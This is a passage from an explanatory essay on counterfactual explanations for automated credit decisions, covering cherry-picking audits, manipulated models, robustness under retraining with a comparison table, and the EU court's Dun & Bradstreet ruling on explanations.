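Hinns and colleagues simulated a provider who explains a random forest's predictions on census data. For each person, the provider runs a random-search version of DiCE with ten seeds and avoids explanations that change sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor receives the model, the code and the seeds, and reruns everything.

The rerun exposes a provider who falsely claims to have chosen the closest explanation each time. A provider who falsely claims to have chosen the one with the fewest changes is harder to catch because many explanations tie. The auditor found no discrepancies in the first ten cases but eight in the first hundred. At that rate, a check of ten random cases would miss the problem about 43% of the time, while a check of 50 would miss it less than 2% of the time. A somewhat larger audit is therefore enough to detect such discrepancies,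 but it can't show whether the provider ran a thousand seeds and declared only ten.

Detection is harder when the auditor doesn't know the seeds. Hinns and colleagues tried 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the search, running each with and without a ban on changing sensitive features. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the run with the ban changed fewer features on average across 500 people. This version of DiCE stops at the first counterfactual it finds, so a ban can prevent useless changes. An auditor who looks for unusually poor scores may therefore find that the dishonest explanations score better.

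An auditor could count, rather than compare scores, how many of the 500 explanations change sex or marital status, since none do under the ban. But the provider could reasonably reply that nobody can act on advice to change sex, and many methods keep such features fixed for this reason. This restriction makes counterfactuals useful as advice, but it can also hide discrimination.

Applicants who pool their explanations have almost no chance of detecting cherry-picking if they know nothing about the model, the methods or the criterion. Hinns and colleagues prove that it is undetectable when all three are unrestricted. One exception is a provider who claims to use a simple model but gives explanations that no such model could produce. For example, a linear model can't reward a higher income for women and penalise it for men unless it has a feature that combines income and gender.

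Brughmans and colleagues recommend fixing the settings and seeds in advance, preferably through standards for a whole industry such as banking. They would also require providers to document their choices and submit them to a third party. Fixing the settings and seeds beforehand seems better than relying on audits afterwards, because a successful rerun shows only that the declared procedure could have produced the explanation.

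A dishonest owner can also build the deception into the model. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained models whose counterfactuals suggested that two groups needed similarly large changes, although much smaller changes would have been enough for one group. The models were about as accurate as ordinary ones. The deception works on gradient-based searches, which can miss a nearer counterfactual. They found that it worked less well when they added random noise to the starting point, let the search change fewer features or used a smaller model. The noise and the smaller model also reduced accuracy.

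### Would several answers help?

Wachter and colleagues suggest that several different counterfactuals may be more helpful than the closest one alone. For instance, a loan applicant who can't earn more may be able to repay a debt. Goethals and colleagues note that a choice of explanations can benefit applicants, even though their interests conflict with the bank's.

Offering several counterfactuals helps someone who wants advice, but it doesn't help much with discrimination. The lender that favours men could offer the applicant an income of 40, no debt, or an income of 35 with a debt of 1. All three answers would be true, but she still wouldn't know that she had scored a point lower because of her sex. A longer list protects her only if someone other than the lender controls what is on it.

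Brughmans and colleagues consider giving people every counterfactual the methods find, but object that this could overwhelm the recipient and reveal too much of the model to competitors. The worry about competitors is justified for a simple model. The original toy lender's boundary is a straight line, so two exact points on it, such as an income of 40 with a debt of 2 and an income of 30 with no debt, reveal the whole line. Counterfactuals would reveal much less about a complicated model. Another option is to merge many counterfactuals into one summary, but someone would have to choose how to merge them.

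The applicant could also choose the change herself and ask the lender to run the model on the edited record. A single query with "man" instead of "woman", and everything else the same, would show whether her sex had changed the decision. This works only if she suspects the right feature and the lender answers honestly.

### When the model changes

Even a well-chosen counterfactual may stop working before the applicant can act on it. Suppose the original toy lender retrains its model and the weight on debt rises from 0.5 to 0.55. An applicant who has raised her income to 40 and still owes 2 now scores 2.9, so the lender refuses her again. With an income of 42, she would have scored 3.1. Clearing the debt would also have worked, because the weight on debt doesn't affect the score of someone who owes nothing.

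If the weight on income falls from 0.1 to 0.095 instead, all three plans fail. The income of 40 scores 2.8, the income of 42 scores 2.99 and having no debt scores 2.85. A margin past the boundary helps, but the size needed depends on how the model changes.

Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, look for counterfactuals that many plausible versions of the model would accept with high confidence. They treat the model's weights as uncertain and measure an update by D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the distribution of the weights stays the same and grows as it shifts. If the old model gives the wanted class a probability of at least 1 − δ, then:

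new probability ≥ (1 − δ) − 2√(D/2)

With δ = 0.05 and D = 0.0003, the new probability is at least 0.93. Once D exceeds about 0.1, the bound falls below 0.5 and no longer guarantees the wanted class. In the worked example, each update added 1% of a breast-cancer dataset and D stayed below 0.0005. The guarantee therefore covers small updates much better than a complete retraining.

### Robust methods on the same changes

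*Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, September 2026) compares six robust methods with two ordinary ones. Kostrzewa and Zięba designed none of the robust methods. In earlier papers, researchers chose their own model changes to test a method against, so results could not be compared across papers.

They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets and generated counterfactuals for cases with an unfavourable prediction. They tested the same counterfactuals on 200 changed versions of each network, 25 for each of eight kinds of change. The changes included retraining from a new random start, resampling the training data, adding or deleting data, flipping some labels, changing the network's structure and slightly altering its weights.

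Two of their measures are easy to confuse. Empirical robustness starts with the counterfactuals that were valid for the original network and gives the average percentage of changed networks that still accept them. End-to-end robustness also counts the cases where a method returned nothing or an invalid answer:

end-to-end robustness = coverage × original validity × empirical robustness

The table gives results for two datasets, one on home-equity credit and one on wine quality. Coverage is the share of cases for which a method returned any answer. Distance is the average change per feature, scaled by the median absolute deviation. RobX appears twice because Kostrzewa and Zięba ran it with two thresholds.

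| Method | Credit: empirical, % | Credit: end-to-end, % | Credit: distance | Wine: empirical, % | Wine: end-to-end, % | Wine: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's method | 52.1 | 52.0 | 0.435 | 60.2 | 60.2 | 0.306 |
| Nearest neighbour | 83.1 | 83.1 | 0.858 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 0.719 |
| RBR | 66.8 | 65.2 | 0.487 | 76.5 | 75.7 | 0.331 |
| ROAR-LIME | 92.7 | 86.2 | 0.477 | 93.1 | 67.8 | 0.407 |
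| APΔS | 94.7 | 93.8 | 0.363 | 95.7 | 95.5 | 0.236 |
| BetaRCE | 97.8 | 97.7 | 0.920 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 0.528 |
| RNCE | 99.2 | 99.2 | 0.948 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 0.857 |
| RobX, balanced | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.959 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.802 |
| RobX, strict | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.367 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.300 |

Counterfactuals from Wachter's method failed on nearly half of the changed credit networks. Yet none of the eight kinds of change altered more than 5% of ordinary predictions on average across the four datasets. Wachter's counterfactuals are much more fragile than ordinary cases because they lie close to the decision boundary, where a small shift in the boundary can change the prediction.

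ROAR-LIME's empirical robustness on the wine data was 93.1%, almost as high as RNCE's. But only 72.8% of its answers were valid for the original network, so its end-to-end robustness was 67.8%, lower than that of returning the nearest real case. ROAR-LIME fits a linear model around the original input and optimises for the worst-case change to that linear model. A poor fit could explain why so many of its answers failed on the original network.

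The most robust method, RobX, also required the largest changes to the input. It moves a counterfactual towards a real case whose surroundings the model classifies confidently. With the strict threshold, its credit counterfactuals were about three times as far from the original input as those from Wachter's method. If the toy applicant's raise grew in proportion, she would need about £31,000 more instead of £10,000. The balanced version of RobX was just as robust on the credit data, and its counterfactuals were about two thirds as far from the original input as the strict version's.

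Robust counterfactuals don't always have to be farther from the original input, however. APΔS, which tests a counterfactual against small random changes to the network's weights, gave closer counterfactuals than Wachter's method on both datasets and was far more robust. On breast-cancer data, its counterfactuals survived 94% of small weight changes but only 11% of retrainings from a new random start. A likely reason is that its safety margin, which Kostrzewa and Zięba set from trial updates, was smaller there. The margin allowed for weight changes roughly four to seven times as large on the credit and wine data.

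All the changed networks learned from the same four datasets. A real lender may retrain after a recession or decide to take fewer risks, and these tests don't show that a counterfactual would still be valid afterwards. The lender could avoid the problem by promising to approve anyone who meets the stated conditions within, say, a year. It would then bear the risk of its own changes instead of requiring every applicant to get a larger raise.

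### What EU law requires

The Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025) deals with what people can demand to know about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet later gave CK information suggesting that her credit standing was very good.

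The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles a person in CK's position to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this requirement. A company may not withhold an explanation because its system is complex. The main purpose of the right is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it.

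Paragraph 62 comes close to describing a counterfactual. For profiling like that in CK's case, the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" it clear enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. This allows such an explanation but doesn't require one. In its non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice writes that such an explanation "could in particular be appropriate".

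The judgment doesn't prescribe a method, a distance function or a number of counterfactuals. A lender could comply with paragraph 62 using either Wachter's method or GeCo, and could apparently choose whether to report an income of 40 or no debt. The rest of the judgment seems to limit that freedom, though. An applicant who hears only about her income can't tell that the lender also used her debt or her sex, and she can hardly contest a use of her data that she doesn't know about. The Court didn't decide whether a single counterfactual is enough, but on this reading it often wouldn't be, whichever method produced it.

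Paragraph 62 is also about what would have led to a different result in the past. It does not require the same change to work after the lender retrains its model.

The Court was more specific about secrecy. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access in such cases. This procedure weakens the objection that a fuller explanation would help competitors, since an authority can examine the model in confidence. The authority could detect cherry-picking only if it also knew which explanations the company had generated and discarded.
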